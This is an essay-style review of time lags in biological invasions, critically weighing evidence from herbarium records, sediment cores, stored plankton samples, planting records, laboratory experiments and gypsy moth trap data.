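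Older records make it possible to detect longer lags. Britain has the oldest first record in the data and the longest average lag, 54 years, while Japan has the shortest, 25 years. Robeck and colleagues suggest that the history of collecting explains some of the variation between regions. Among species, Hyndman and colleagues found that those with earlier first specimens tended to have longer lags, with correlations of −0.62 in New Zealand and −0.70 in the Midwest between the year of the first specimen and lag length. They consider this almost certainly an artefact, partly because recent arrivals have had no time to show long lags, as in Kowarik's data.

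Larkin tested for this using only the first 50 years of data for each species, and the relationship disappeared. But with the shorter record, 43% of the series that had shown a lag no longer fitted a two-part model, so an ecologist analysing those plants 50 years after their first specimens would have missed at least that share of the lags.

Species that have invaded several regions can help show whether a lag depends on the species or the region. Of 1,292 such species, 12% lagged in every region, 58% in some and 30% in none. Robeck and colleagues infer that for most species, whether a lag occurs depends on the region, and that species without lags behave more consistently across regions than species with them.

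Chance alone would give similar numbers. If every series had an independent 35% probability of showing a lag, a species present in two regions would lag in both 12% of the time, in one 46% and in neither 42%. For three regions, the figures are 4% in all, 68% in one or two and 27% in none. The counts imply an average of about 2.7 regions per species, and the observed percentages are close to what a mixture of such cases would produce. Species that never lag would also outnumber those that always do, because lags are the less common result. The comparison is good evidence that a species' lag in one country is a poor guide to whether it will lag in another, but it doesn't show that anything about the regions is responsible, since errors in detecting lags would scatter the results in the same way.

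### Did better climates end the lags?

Robeck and colleagues propose that many lags end through what they call climate discovery. People may first introduce a plant where the climate barely suits it. Its population grows slowly there until its seeds spread to a more suitable climate or people introduce it to one.

To test this, they compared the climates where botanists collected each species during and after its lag. They used eight measures of temperature and rainfall, all from a single climate map for 1950–2000 so that climate change could not create a difference. For each species, they calculated the distance between the average climates of the two periods, allowing for how much the measures vary and how they are correlated. Then they shuffled the records between the two periods 1,000 times to see how large a distance chance would produce.

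Only 553 species had a lag of at least five years and enough records both during and after it. For 446 of them (81%), the average climate where the species was recorded shifted significantly. On average, 44% of the later records came from climates outside the range occupied during the lag. Annual mean temperature contributed most often to the difference, and the later sites were generally colder. The exceptions include feathertop Rhodes grass in Australia, which occupied much the same climates before and after its lag ended. In South Africa, only 6 of the 27 species tested showed a shift.

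A plant that spreads will enter new climates whatever caused it to spread, so a shift in climate is not enough to show that climate ended the lag. Robeck and colleagues tried to address this in two ways. First, they measured how far each species' later records lay outside its earlier geographical area, and found that in the United States, Britain and Australia the species that expanded most had entered fewer new climates. Second, they took 1,849 species without lags, split each one's records into an earlier and a later part at random points, and found that the climate distances between the two parts were significantly smaller than in the species with lags.

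This control is weaker than it seems, because the yearly model counts a species as having no lag if its share of alien specimens never detectably rose. Many such species may have expanded little and entered few new climates for that reason alone. A better comparison group would be species known to have spread just as far without any delay.

Small samples can also exaggerate the shift. The distance between the two climates was smaller in species with more records from the lag phase. Robeck and colleagues suggest that large early populations may have had less new climate left to enter, or that more records may have given a more accurate picture of where the species already grew. They conclude that climate discovery may play a role, but they cannot rule out sampling problems or evolutionary change.

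They also did not test whether the new climates suited the plants better. They compared the two periods without reference to the climates of each species' native range. If the lags ended because the plants reached climates that suited them better, the later sites should resemble the native range more closely than the earlier ones did, or the plants should grow faster there. The later sites may have been colder only because the expanding ranges had the most room to grow in colder areas.

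### Which plants lag

A plant that can fertilize itself doesn't need a neighbour to set seed, so it should suffer less from Allee effects and be less likely to lag. Robeck and colleagues found only partial support for this in data on 1,731 species. Annuals were less likely to lag than perennials among self-fertilizing plants, but more likely to lag among plants that need pollen from another individual. Neither trait was related to the length of the lag.

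Perennials made up 63% of the 88 species with lags of more than a century, but they are about 60% of all the species in the trait data, so the excess is very small. Robeck and colleagues report it as significant, apparently because they tested it against an even split.

Studies have found opposite effects of growth form on lag length. Larkin expected fast-maturing herbs to have the shortest lags but found shorter ones in woody plants. He suggests this was because gardeners had planted the shrubs widely and birds and other animals had carried their seeds. Osunkoya and colleagues found the reverse in Queensland, where lags averaged 54 years in trees and 35 in herbs. None of the factors Larkin tested explained much of the variation. The best predictor in Queensland was the time since the first record, but this mostly reflects the artefact that Hyndman and colleagues had pointed out.

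### Birds and hoofed mammals

Estimates for animals are much scarcer. Aagaard and Lockwood (2013), in *Exotic birds show lags in population growth*, fitted broken lines to records of introduced birds in Hawaii. They found lags in 15 of 17 species, lasting from 8 to 39 years with a mean of 17. Body size, breadth of habitat and diet, and the scale of the introductions did not explain why some lags were longer than others. Hyndman and colleagues note that this analysis allowed only two segments and did not account for how the variance of a count changes with its size. The high proportion of bird species with lags may therefore have some of the same causes as the high proportions in the early plant studies.

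Kelly and colleagues avoided the problem of collecting effort by using population counts of introduced ungulates (hoofed mammals). They compiled 36 populations with a known number of founders and at least one later count. From each species' lifespan, age at maturity and number of young, they calculated how fast it could grow without limits, then compared this with how fast each population had grown. Reindeer on St Matthew Island in Alaska increased from 29 to 6,000 in 19 years, doubling every 2.47 years, close to the predicted 2.40 years. Seventeen populations grew significantly more slowly than predicted, and Kelly and colleagues classed these as prolonged lags.

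This comparison separates slow growth from an inherent lag, which the specimen studies could not do well. But 28 of the populations had only two counts, one at introduction and one later, which can't show whether growth ever sped up. A herd that predators or hunters held to a steady moderate growth rate would also count as lagged.

The timing of the second count matters even more. Kelly and colleagues used each population's largest recorded size, however long after the introduction it was counted. All 12 populations counted more than 30 years after introduction fell into the lagged group, compared with 5 of the other 24. Banteng, a wild ox, had 158 years to grow from 20 animals to 10,000 in Australia. The population may have stayed small for a century and then multiplied, or it may have reached 10,000 early and stopped growing because it ran out of food or space. The average growth rate would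 be the same either way.

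## Sediment cores, stored samples and outside triggers

Sediment cores and stored plankton samples can show whether a species was present before its first record, and sometimes how common it was. Unlike specimen labels and herd counts, they don't depend on somebody having noticed the species. Shells sink into mud regardless, and a plankton sample may contain rare animals that nobody meant to catch.

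### A clam in the Adriatic

In 2000 biologists found *Anadara transversa*, a North American clam, along 200 km of Italian coast between Venice and Ancona. The clams were large and numerous, which suggests they had not just arrived. In *Historical ecology of a biological invasion* (2017), Albano, Gallmetzer and colleagues looked for earlier shells in sediment cores from two sites about 15 km apart, off the Po delta.

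At both sites the deepest *Anadara* shells lay 80–90 cm down, in mud from about 1976. The layers just above held fewer than five specimens each, rarely longer than 5 mm, a size the clam reaches within days of settling. In layers from the late 1990s, numbers rose about tenfold and shells grew past 10 mm, the length at which the clam can breed. The detection lag was therefore about 25 years. The first Adriatic record came from dredging surveys of edible clams, whose mesh of at least 6 mm, and usually 12 mm or more, would have let most of the earlier *Anadara* through.

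Albano and colleagues dated the mud with two methods, which agreed well. The first uses lead-210, a radioactive form of lead that settles from the air. It loses half its activity every 22 years, so deeper mud contains less of it. The decline with depth implied that about 2.3 cm of mud built up each year. At that rate, 85 cm takes 37 years to form. The youngest date at the top of the cores is 2013, so the mud 85 cm down dates to 1976. The second method uses amino acids, which living animals build in a left-handed form. After death, some of them slowly convert to the right-handed form. The researchers measured this change in nearly 500 shells of a native clam, *Corbula gibba*, and used radiocarbon dates from 11 shells to help convert it into years.

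Neither method dated the *Anadara* shells themselves, and a shell may be younger than the mud around it because burrowing animals and currents stir the seabed. Lead-210 hardly changed through the top 20 cm of these cores, which is a sign of mixing. That depth represents about nine years of mud, so a shell that settled in 1985 could have ended up in a layer from 1976. That would shorten the detection lag to about 15 years.

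The cores also contain evidence about why the clam stayed small. Nutrient pollution feeds algae, which use up oxygen near the seabed as they decay. Researchers had reported no episodes of very low oxygen there between 1911 and 1972, but such episodes became frequent in the early 1970s. The low oxygen should have favoured *Anadara*, which has haemoglobin in its blood and tolerates such conditions. *Corbula*, which also tolerates them, increased to two or three times its earlier abundance.

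Albano and colleagues think that metal pollution held *Anadara* back. Mercury in the mud peaked during the same decades, at 1.34 parts per million at one site and 0.94 at the other, and levels above about 0.7 are likely to harm seabed animals. Young clams of two native kinds also became rare in those layers. They suggest that *Anadara* larvae kept arriving in ships' ballast water but died before they could breed, until the metals declined around 2000.

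This explanation rests on timing at two neighbouring sites. The researchers did not test larvae in contaminated mud, and the river's flow and nutrient load changed at about the same time. *Corbula* thrived throughout the mercury peak, so the metals did not harm all clam species. If the explanation is right, *Anadara* had been introduced by the 1970s but had not become established, at least at these sites. Adults may have been breeding in cleaner water elsewhere along the coast.

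The earlier date also makes shipping the more likely route. Biologists had found the clam in Turkey in 1977, so a first arrival in 2000 could have come with farmed Turkish mussels. But Turkey began farming mussels only in the 1990s, too late to explain the earlier arrival.

### Arrivals found in collections

*Philornis downsi* is an introduced fly in the Galápagos whose larvae feed on the blood of nestlings. Studies of Darwin's finches associate it with the death of 62–100% of the young. Researchers first identified it in finch nests in 1997. *Genetic variation in the invasive avian parasite, Philornis downsi* (Dudaniec, Gardner and colleagues, 2008) reports that it was later found among insects collected in 1964, so the detection lag was at least 33 years. The old specimens don't show how common the fly was. It may have stayed rare for three decades, or it may have been killing nestlings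 all along in nests that nobody examined.

Albano and colleagues mention two similar cases. An old capture of *Fistularia commersonii*, a fish that entered the Mediterranean through the Suez Canal, put its arrival 25 years earlier than previously thought. Shells in an old collection suggest that *Mytilopsis leucophaeata*, a brackish-water mussel, was in Britain about 150 years earlier than biologists had thought, perhaps by 1800. Both finds depended on luck, so they are weak evidence of how long such lags usually are. As with isolated early plant specimens, the first animals may have died out before a second introduction.

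### The water fleas of Lake Mendota

*The Invasion Ecology of Sleeper Populations* (Spear, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) defines a sleeper population as an introduced population that sustains itself at low abundance but can break out if its environment changes. Without such a change it would stay rare indefinitely, unlike a population in an inherent lag.

Some ecologists suspect that sleeper populations are common. Most species, including invasive aquatic ones, are rare in most of the places where they live, and ordinary surveys often miss rare populations. In a Chicago waterway, crews needed 93 person-days of electrofishing to find Asian carp, while tests for carp DNA in the water took less than one person-day.

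Their main example is the spiny water flea, *Bythotrephes longimanus*, a predatory crustacean about 1 cm long. In September 2009, students pulled a net through Lake Mendota in Wisconsin and caught hundreds. Scientists had sampled the lake's plankton every two weeks in the ice-free season since 1976 without reporting any. The biologist Jake Walsh told the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2017) that scientists first assumed the animals had arrived recently, perhaps in a bait bucket.

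Walsh, Munoz and Vander Zanden (2016), in *Outbreak of an undetected invasive species triggered by a climate anomaly*, then searched stored samples that nobody had counted, including all of those from 2003 to 2008 and the autumn ones from 1997 to 2002. A sample from October 2008 contained two water fleas. They also took a sediment core and sieved it for tail spines, which preserve well in mud. The deepest spines lay in a layer dated to 1994, give or take five years, and spines were much more numerous in the layer dated to 2009. According to Spear and colleagues, as many as 200 rounds of sampling had missed the population.

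A population at low density can still be very large. Walsh and colleagues put the detection limit at 0.7 animals per cubic metre. Lake Mendota holds about 500 million cubic metres of water, so an evenly spread population just below that limit would number about 350 million. It would be far less likely to die out by chance than a handful of founders.

The outbreak came in the unusually cool summer of 2009. That July was Madison's coolest since at least 1895, with a mean air temperature of 18.7°C instead of the usual 21.9°C, and the lake's surface never passed 25°C. Water fleas grow poorly above that temperature, which the surface usually exceeds in July and August, and the cooler water below has too little oxygen for them. The lake bottom had also warmed early that spring, so eggs resting in the mud could hatch about five weeks sooner than in other cool years.

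In a population model by Walsh and colleagues, these conditions increased the store of eggs about fourteenfold in a year. The next three Julys were warmer than average, and July 2012 was the hottest on record, but the water fleas remained abundant. In the model, eggs from the mud kept replenishing them, and the population fell back below the detection limit only after three or four very hot years in a row.

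The cool summer is a plausible trigger, but the evidence for it comes from one outbreak. The surface also stayed below 25°C in 1996, 1997, 1998 and 2004 without an outbreak. Walsh and colleagues attribute this to later hatching, but with only one outbreak to explain, it is easy to find some condition unique to that year.

The length of the quiet period is also less certain than the presence of water fleas before 2009. The two animals in the stored sample could have belonged to a population that arrived in 2008. Only the spines suggest that water fleas were present in the 1990s, and the five-year margin covers uncertainty in the mud's age but not any movement of spines within it. The model can't show when water fleas arrived, because Walsh and colleagues started it with eggs already in the lake in 1999. They also acknowledge that water fleas may have kept arriving from Lake Michigan, about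 120 km away, or from undiscovered populations nearby. In that case, the lake may not have had a self-sustaining population before the outbreak.

### Older spines and the problem of mixing

Biologists long believed that the spiny water flea reached North America in ballast water around 1980. In *Early presence of Bythotrephes cederströmii*, which uses a different scientific name for the animal, DeWeese, Favot and colleagues (2021) reported finding its remains in mud from the early 1900s in four lakes in Minnesota and Ontario. In one lake, some remains were in mud from before 1650.

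To check for sediment mixing in the two Minnesota lakes, the researchers measured beryllium-7, which falls from the atmosphere and loses half its activity every 53 days. Mud that still contains it must have been at the surface within the past few months. They detected it 2 cm down in Lake Kabetogama and 3 cm down in Lake Mille Lacs. Mud accumulates quickly in Kabetogama, so mixing could make remains there seem at most 4 years too old. In Mille Lacs, where mud accumulates slowly, the error could reach 20 years, which is still too small to put remains from the 1980s in layers from the early 1900s.

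Other evidence made DeWeese and colleagues doubt their result and call it preliminary. They searched three older cores, taken in 1994, 2001 and 2005, before anyone had caught water fleas in those lakes. If the result was right, these cores should also have contained early remains, but they had none, although one supplied less than a gram of dry mud. Net surveys of Kabetogama between 1978 and 2003 had also caught no water fleas, which was unlikely if the animals were as common as the remains suggested.

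Kontou, Ascough and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the history of the invasive spiny water flea in North America*, dated the spines themselves. Nuclear tests sharply raised the amount of radiocarbon in the air from the mid-1950s, and animals that lived afterwards carry the excess. The researchers pooled spines from Leech Lake, Ontario, into 12 batches. Only the oldest batch, from mud dated to 1905–1945, lacked the excess. Spines that had slipped down from recent layers would have carried it, so the oldest batch must consist mainly of animals that lived before about 1954. Nets first caught the species in that lake in 2005.

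Carbon from old rock can make water animals seem older than they are. Kontou and colleagues consider this unlikely because the local bedrock contains very little carbonate and the radiocarbon results match the ages of the mud. They also found spines from at least the late nineteenth century in seven Ontario lakes, and none in four lakes where nobody had ever caught the species. But the nineteenth-century dates come from the mud layers that held the spines, and only the batch from Leech Lake directly confirms a presence before the 1950s.

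Spines in these lakes became much more common from the 1990s, so the first catches followed a real increase. Kontou and colleagues point to the summer of 1992, the region's coldest since 1878, as a possible trigger like the one in Lake Mendota. New water fleas from Europe may also have arrived and interbred with the old population or replaced it, though inspectors have never found the species in ballast water from ocean-going ships. The species may also be native to North America, in which case there was no introduction there from which to measure a lag.

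### Triggers and missing partners

Spear and colleagues list about twenty cases in which an outside change ended a period of low abundance, including two models in which it could do so. Some of these changes involved food or grazing. On Macquarie Island, south of Australia, introduced cats had little effect on native birds for 60 years. Then people brought rabbits, which fed a larger cat population, and the cats wiped out two native bird species. On Santa Cruz Island, off California, fennel stayed sparse for more than a century and spread after people removed the livestock.

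A gradual change can also end a lag if it crosses a threshold to which the species responds. Common cordgrass stayed scarce on the German island of Sylt for about 15 years. Researchers think it increased once warmer springs passed the temperatures it needs to germinate (about 4°C) and photosynthesize (about 7°C).

A list of outbreaks can't show how often such changes cause outbreaks, because it omits populations that stayed rare through similar changes. Researchers also often have to look for the trigger after the outbreak, among whatever changed at the right time.

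The cause is much clearer when the invader could not reproduce without the missing factor. People planted three foreign fig species in Florida as ornamentals. The native fig wasps did not pollinate them, so the trees set no seed. Decades later the figs' own wasps arrived, and the trees began to reproduce and spread into places where they now strangle native trees. Planting more figs would not have ended this lag, though it might have ended one caused by an Allee effect. Spear and colleagues include the figs among their sleeper populations, but their definition requires a population to be reproducing, so the trees did not qualify until the wasps arrived.

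Other plants on the list needed different partner species before they could spread. Yellow bush lupine spread in Tasmania after people introduced bumblebees, and pines spread on Isla Victoria in Argentina after fungi that live on their roots arrived.

### Telling the histories apart

When a species suddenly appears in large numbers, its population may have been growing steadily unnoticed, conditions may have kept it at low density until they changed, or it may have arrived shortly before. Dated samples can distinguish these histories if they record abundance as well as presence.

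Stored samples from Lake Mendota rule out steady growth since the 1990s. If ten water fleas had arrived in 1994 and multiplied at a constant yearly rate to reach 300 per cubic metre, the density in autumn 2009, they would have increased almost fivefold each year. Their density would have been about 60 per cubic metre in autumn 2008, 13 in 2007 and nearly 3 in 2006. All are well above the detection limit, but the stored samples contained only two animals. With more founders or an earlier arrival, growth would have been slower and the densities in those years even higher.

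The samples do not rule out an arrival in 2008, because water fleas can multiply from a few eggs to a large population within months, so the case against a recent arrival depends on the spines. The Adriatic cores are more decisive because they contain two decades of scarce, small *Anadara* shells, with no sustained increase before the late 1990s. The Galápagos flies from 1964 rule out a recent arrival but can't show whether the population grew steadily or was held at low density.

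A single live animal is even harder to interpret. In 2017 one bloody red shrimp turned up in Duluth–Superior harbour, the first known in Lake Superior. It could have been a stray, a recent founder or a member of a population that had lived there for years.

Managers can choose the wrong response if they get a species' history wrong. California officials blamed each fruit fly outbreak on a new introduction and concentrated on restricting ships. That could not have stopped the outbreaks if the flies were already living there undetected, as Spear and colleagues also think.

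## Experiments and field studies with a known start

Much of the uncertainty about past lags comes from not knowing when a species arrived or in what numbers. Lebouvier and colleagues note that field studies of the earliest stages of accidental introductions are rare. Deliberate introductions avoid this problem because someone who plants a tree or releases an insect knows the date and usually the number of founders, and can look for offspring every year. For a few other species, ecologists have directly measured growth or reproduction in sparse populations, so they don't have to infer an Allee effect from the shape of a curve.

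### Dated plantings in Hawaii

In 1919 the botanist Harold Lyon began planting hundreds of foreign species in the Manoa Valley near Honolulu, on 111 hectares of degraded wet forest and former sugar cane fields. He worked for the Hawaiian Sugar Planters' Association and wanted trees that could restore damaged watersheds. He usually planted 6 to 30 individuals of a species, weeded around them at first, and then mostly left them alone. From 1921 to 1950 he and the grounds manager, Ed Caum, reported every year on which species were escaping across the valley. The site later became an arboretum, and its staff continued the observations.

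Daehler used these records to study 23 of the planted species that later became invasive pests. He measured the time from first planting to the first record of self-sown seedlings. It averaged 14 years for the 21 woody species (range 2 to 22) and 5 years for the two herbs. None of the 23 began to spread between 23 and 89 years after planting. By the same measure, Kowarik's averages were 170 years for trees and 131 for shrubs.

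Daehler suggests several reasons for the difference. Tropical plants can grow all year and cold rarely limits them. Lyon also planted in recovering vegetation close to semi-natural forest, so seeds had somewhere suitable to land, and he searched for seedlings every year. Kowarik's figures came from city plantings and infrequent floras, which often lacked these advantages.

The Hawaiian records cover 89 years, so they could not show a lag of 170 years. The choice of species widens the gap further, because Daehler included only species that people already recognized as pests. A tree planted in 1920 that first seeded itself in 1990 might not have caused enough trouble to be on the list by 2009, when he published. His finding of no lags longer than 22 years therefore applies only to plants that had become pests within the period.

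For many of the trees, Daehler's own table does not support his conclusion that all the invaders began spreading within a few years of reaching maturity. For 11 of the 23 species, the first recorded escape came at least ten years after the latest age at which he expects the plant to first reproduce. The African tulip tree, for example, first reproduces three or four years after planting in Hawaii. Lyon planted it in 1920, and its escape was first recorded in 1938.

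The planting dates suggest that something about the valley or the observers caused part of this delay. The 15 species planted between 1920 and 1923 took 17 years on average to escape, while the eight planted from 1927 onwards took only 6. Sixteen of the 23 escapes were first recorded between 1937 and 1943. Lyon and Caum may have searched more thoroughly in those years, in which case the true lags were shorter than the recorded ones. The recovering vegetation may also have become a better place for seedlings. Either way, the contrast between woody plants and herbs is doubtful, because both herbs were planted in the 1930s and the six woody species planted from 1927 onwards escaped almost as quickly.

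Daehler proposes using field trials to screen valuable plants before people distribute them, but ten years of observation would have caught only 8 of his 23 species. Catching all of them would have taken 22 years.

His results are good evidence that plants introduced into suitable habitat can escape within two decades. They do not cover the lag between a plant's first appearance in the wild and its rapid spread, which specimen studies try to measure. Daehler describes one experiment that followed an introduced species through that later period. Memmott and colleagues (2005) released insects in groups of different sizes and monitored their growth and spread. The smaller groups took longer to reach a given size, but all of them grew exponentially, so the delay was an inherent lag. The experiment covered only one insect species, so it doesn't rule out an Allee effect in others.

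### Wasps that died out late

When the start is known, researchers can also watch introductions fail. In *Time-lag in extinction dynamics in experimental populations*, Vercken, Vincent and colleagues (2013) followed 108 laboratory populations of *Trichogramma chilonis*, a minute wasp that lays its eggs inside moth eggs, for five generations of 9 to 12 days each. They founded each population with 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 mated females and gave it either two or ten patches of about 46 moth eggs per generation. The wasps came from three strains, collected in Taiwan, Vietnam and Réunion.

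Within two generations, the populations grew to the size their habitat could support, and most extinctions came in generations three to five. With only two patches of eggs, populations founded by five or fewer females were much more likely to die out than those with more founders, but with ten patches the number of founders made no difference.

This is odd, because by the third generation the small groups had caught up in numbers. Vercken and colleagues suggest a genetic Allee effect. A few founders carry little genetic variation, and a small population loses more of it by chance in each generation, so it can still lack variation after it has grown as large as its neighbours. But they did not measure that loss. In a separate test, they founded populations with a female and either her brother or an unrelated male, and found no sign that inbreeding was harmful. They also offer a non-genetic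 explanation. Fierce competition for a small supply of eggs can make numbers swing from one generation to the next, which can magnify small differences in how a population started.

The strain mattered at least as much as the number of founders. About 5% of the Réunion populations died out, compared with 40–60% of the others. Vercken and colleagues think the Réunion wasps may already have been better suited to laboratory conditions.

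These populations grew fast from the start, so they had no lag phase. But a field observer who found a wasp population at full size two generations after its release would probably have called it established. The experiment shows that this judgment can be premature, and that the number of founders can still matter after its effect no longer shows in the counts. The experiment ended after five generations, so it can't show how many of the surviving populations would have lasted.

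The wasps showed no ordinary Allee effect. Growth per wasp was highest when there were fewest wasps, even when the researchers left out the first generation, whose mothers had mated before the experiment began. This is weak evidence about wild wasps, because each population lived in a tube 10 cm long with plenty of food, no predators and mates that were easy to find. Vercken and colleagues point out that laboratory populations usually grow past dangerously low numbers within a generation, whereas wild ones may stay small for much longer.

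### Flour beetles that could not evolve

One proposed cause of lags is that founders must adapt before they can spread. Testing this requires populations that are identical except that some cannot evolve. Szűcs, Vahsen and colleagues (2017) ran such a test with red flour beetles, a common pest of stored grain, in *Rapid adaptive evolution in novel environments acts as an architect of population range expansion*.

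Researchers moved beetles from wheat flour to a medium that was almost entirely corn flour, in which each beetle at first left just over one descendant per generation. Each population started with 20 adults in the first of a row of boxes connected by small holes. Once a generation, about every five weeks, the researchers opened the holes for a day, let the beetles disperse and counted them. In half of the populations, the counted beetles laid the eggs for the next generation. In the other half, the researchers replaced every beetle with one from the original stock. This kept the number of beetles in each box the same but removed any adaptation to corn flour.

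After six generations, the populations that could evolve were 2.9 times as large as the others and had spread 46% faster. The difference was clear by the third generation. When the researchers then reared beetles from both groups under the same conditions, the evolved beetles' growth rate on corn flour was more than twice that of the stock.

Beetles at the front might also have evolved to disperse more. The measurements suggested this, but they varied too much to be statistically significant. Szűcs and colleagues put their estimates of growth and dispersal into the standard formula for the speed of an advancing front, which predicted that the evolving populations would spread 39% faster, close to the observed figure. Faster growth accounted for 29 of those 39 percentage points and greater dispersal for at most 10.

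The replacement method makes this strong evidence that adaptation caused the difference. If anything, the method favoured the beetles that could not evolve, because they received unrelated newcomers every generation and so avoided the inbreeding of a small, isolated population. A population whose growth rate more than doubles while it is small would also show a prolonged lag.

The experiment fits some lags better than others. Three generations of flour beetles take less than four months, and few people would notice a lag that short in the wild. Three generations of a tree that first sets seed at 20 take 60 years. If wild species adapt in about as many generations, adaptation could explain long lags in trees. But if an insect breeds every year and stays rare for three decades, either its new environment is harder to adapt to or the lag has another cause. The beetles also had two advantages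 that a few related animals arriving in a ship's hold may lack. They came from a stock of more than 2,000, which probably held much of the genetic variation they needed, and they could survive on corn flour without adapting.

Evolution also made the outcomes harder to predict. The evolving populations varied widely in size, although all began with the same number of beetles in the same food. *Rapid trait evolution drives increased speed and variance in experimental range expansions* (Weiss-Lehman, Hufbauer and Melbourne, 2017) found that when beetles spread through their usual food, evolution at the front increased both their average speed and the variation in speed between populations. *Evolution is more repeatable in the introduction than range expansion phase of colonization* (Tittes, Weiss-Lehman and colleagues, 2023) compared genetic changes over eight generations and found that populations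 adapted in more similar ways during introduction and establishment than during spread. So one introduction of a species may be a poor guide to how fast the next will spread, even in the same habitat.

### Cordgrass without enough pollen

Field tests can show whether sparse populations have trouble reproducing in nature, which laboratory boxes can't. The clearest one in a plant comes from *Spartina alterniflora*, a cordgrass from the Atlantic coast of North America that reached Willapa Bay in Washington State in the 1890s. According to *Shorebird Use of Smooth Cordgrass (Spartina alterniflora) Meadows in Willapa Bay, Washington*, the grass spread so slowly at first that few people worried about it until the 1980s. After about a century it covered roughly 60 of 230 square kilometres.

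Davis, Taylor and colleagues (2004), in *Pollen limitation causes an Allee effect in a wind-pollinated invasive grass*, compared plants in dense meadows with plants at the sparse edge of the invasion. The meadow plants received about nine times as much pollen and set about eight times as much seed. To check whether the edge was simply a worse place to grow, the researchers also added pollen by hand to some plants and kept it away from others. They concluded that the sparse plants were short of pollen.

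Botanists had generally assumed that wind-pollinated plants get enough pollen. Heather Davis explains in UC Davis' *pollination find could lead cordgrass control* that people think the air always has plenty of pollen because they get hay fever, but that pollen is fragile and short-lived.

An isolated cordgrass plant can spread vegetatively without seed, so the Allee effect in this species is weak. Taylor, Davis and colleagues (2004), in *Consequences of an Allee Effect in the Invasion of a Pacific Estuary by Spartina alterniflora*, studied the invasion with two models, one of which simulated where the plants grew. The Allee effect slowed the spread in both models. With the effect included, the mean rate of spread was about 19% a year.

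That rate can make a steadily spreading plant look dormant. If the grass grew by 19% every year and covered 60 square kilometres after a century, it would have started at less than 2 square metres, reached about a hectare after 50 years, and covered just under 2 square kilometres after 80. People living around the bay would have seen almost no grass for two generations, then what looked like a sudden invasion.

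This calculation leaves out the Allee effect's main consequence, that the early rate should have been lower than the later one. If so, the grass must have started from a larger patch to cover the same area by the 1990s. Nobody recorded how much grass there was in the early decades, so we can't tell how much of the delay was inherent and how much came from the shortage of pollen. The field experiment showed that sparse plants set less seed, and the models show that this is enough to slow the invasion. Neither finding implies that the lag ended at a particular moment.

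*Population dynamics and control of invasive Spartina alterniflora* compares the shortage of pollen with another proposed explanation, that the number of new plants varies with sea surface temperature. The two could act together, since warm years might produce more seedlings and so bring plants closer to one another.

*Monitoring the Invasion of Spartina alterniflora from 1993 to 2014* reports a lag of nearly 50 years for this grass in Willapa Bay, but only about three years in Yueqing Bay, China. Satellite images of Yueqing Bay show the grass covering 4 hectares in 1993 and 96 in 1996. The area almost tripled each year on average, which is hardly a lag. The study attributes this period to adaptation and an Allee effect, but neither explanation can be tested with the images. It is easy to use an Allee effect measured in one bay to explain a delay in another, even where there may have been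 no delay.

### The gypsy moth's threshold

A strong Allee effect is harder to measure, because the populations that matter most are too sparse to find. The gypsy moth is an exception. Traps baited with the scent that females use to attract mates catch males even where there are very few. The US Department of Agriculture sets more than 100,000 of these traps a year along the edge of the moth's North American range.

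Tobin, Whitmire and colleagues (2007), in *Invasion speed is affected by geographical variation in the strength of Allee effects*, used the catches from 1996 to 2004 to estimate the number of moths in every 5 by 5 km square. They compared each square's estimate with the next year's, leaving out empty squares and those close to areas treated against the moth. Then they grouped the squares by starting density and calculated the proportion of each group in which numbers had held steady or risen. They defined the Allee threshold as the lowest density at which this proportion reached one half.

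They recorded only whether numbers fell, because counting errors distort the growth rate too much at low density. If a square has two moths per trap in both years but the first count finds only one, the population seems to have doubled. Whether numbers fell is a cruder measure, but a few bad counts affect it less. The method also found the right threshold in simulated populations.

The threshold was 2.2 moths per trap in Wisconsin and 20.7 in West Virginia, Virginia and North Carolina. These figures count only trapped males, so they don't show how many moths a colony needs. In Ohio, Indiana and Illinois, the method gave no threshold because moth numbers held up in fewer than half of the squares at any density. Tobin and colleagues suggest that either the Allee effect is especially strong there or the region is generally poor habitat, with fewer of the trees the caterpillars prefer. The second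 explanation seems more likely because the moths did poorly at high densities as well as low ones.

The female moth cannot fly, so a sparse colony may leave many females unmated. Tobin, Robinet and colleagues (2009), in *The role of Allee effects in gypsy moth, Lymantria dispar (L.), invasions*, consider this a primary cause of the Allee effect and find the role of predators unclear. But the link between male numbers and mating success seems much the same everywhere, so it doesn't explain why the threshold was nine times as high in the southern region as in Wisconsin. Moths arriving from outbreaks elsewhere may add to sparse colonies in some regions, which would make the threshold there look lower.

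Some of the apparent failures may not have been colonies. A trap can catch a stray male in a square where nothing is breeding. If it catches none the next year, the square counts as a population that declined, while squares that were empty in the first year are left out. This would exaggerate the Allee effect, but it is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because the same method found a very low threshold in Wisconsin.

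*Critical patch size generated by Allee effect in gypsy moth, Lymantria dispar* (2011) reports that the area a colony covered, and not only its density, affected whether it persisted, as theory predicts. In a small patch, a larger share of the moths are near the edge, where they can wander off and fail to mate.

Tobin and colleagues also found that the front moved more slowly in years when the Allee effect was stronger. The correlations were −0.74 in Wisconsin, −0.88 in Ohio, Indiana and Illinois, and −0.95 in the southern region, each from no more than eight pairs of years. This agrees with the models, but the two quantities are not independent because both come from the same traps. The researchers judged the strength of the effect by how often the sparsest populations shrank, and the speed by how far lines of equal catch moved. If sparse populations shrink in a bad year, those lines will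 move outwards more slowly or retreat, whether or not an Allee effect caused the decline. Outside Wisconsin, numbers also held up poorly in dense populations in the last years of the study, so some of the slow years were probably bad for moths at any density.

### Why the moth advances in pulses

In *Allee effects and pulsed invasion by the gypsy moth* (2006), Johnson, Liebhold and colleagues counted the counties the government newly quarantined each year from 1960 to 2002 and found a peak about every four years. They attributed these pulses to most distant colonies failing until the population behind them is large, which is the explanation Liebhold and Tobin report.

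Johnson and colleagues tested the explanation with a model of 1,000 places in a row. In the model, most moths move short distances, but half a percent of each population jumps far ahead. They set the growth curve to match trap data from Virginia and West Virginia, where the threshold was about 17 moths per trap and populations tended to decline above about 687.

Their growth equation shows how slowly a successful colony can start. Without migration or random variation, a colony that has stood at 10 moths per trap for two years falls to about 5 in the next. One that has stood at 20 rises to 24, 38, 93 and 309 over the next four years, nearly doubling in the first two and growing eightfold in the last two. A new colony sends out enough moths to found others beyond it only once it is large, so the front does not advance until then.

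In the full model, the front advanced in pulses about four years apart, like the real one. The pulses disappeared when the researchers removed either the Allee effect or the long jumps. They had fitted the model to the moth's population sizes and outbreak cycle, not to the timing of its spread, so the match is better evidence than if they had fitted it to the pulses. They chose the number and length of the jumps arbitrarily, but moderate changes to most of the settings did not remove the pulses.

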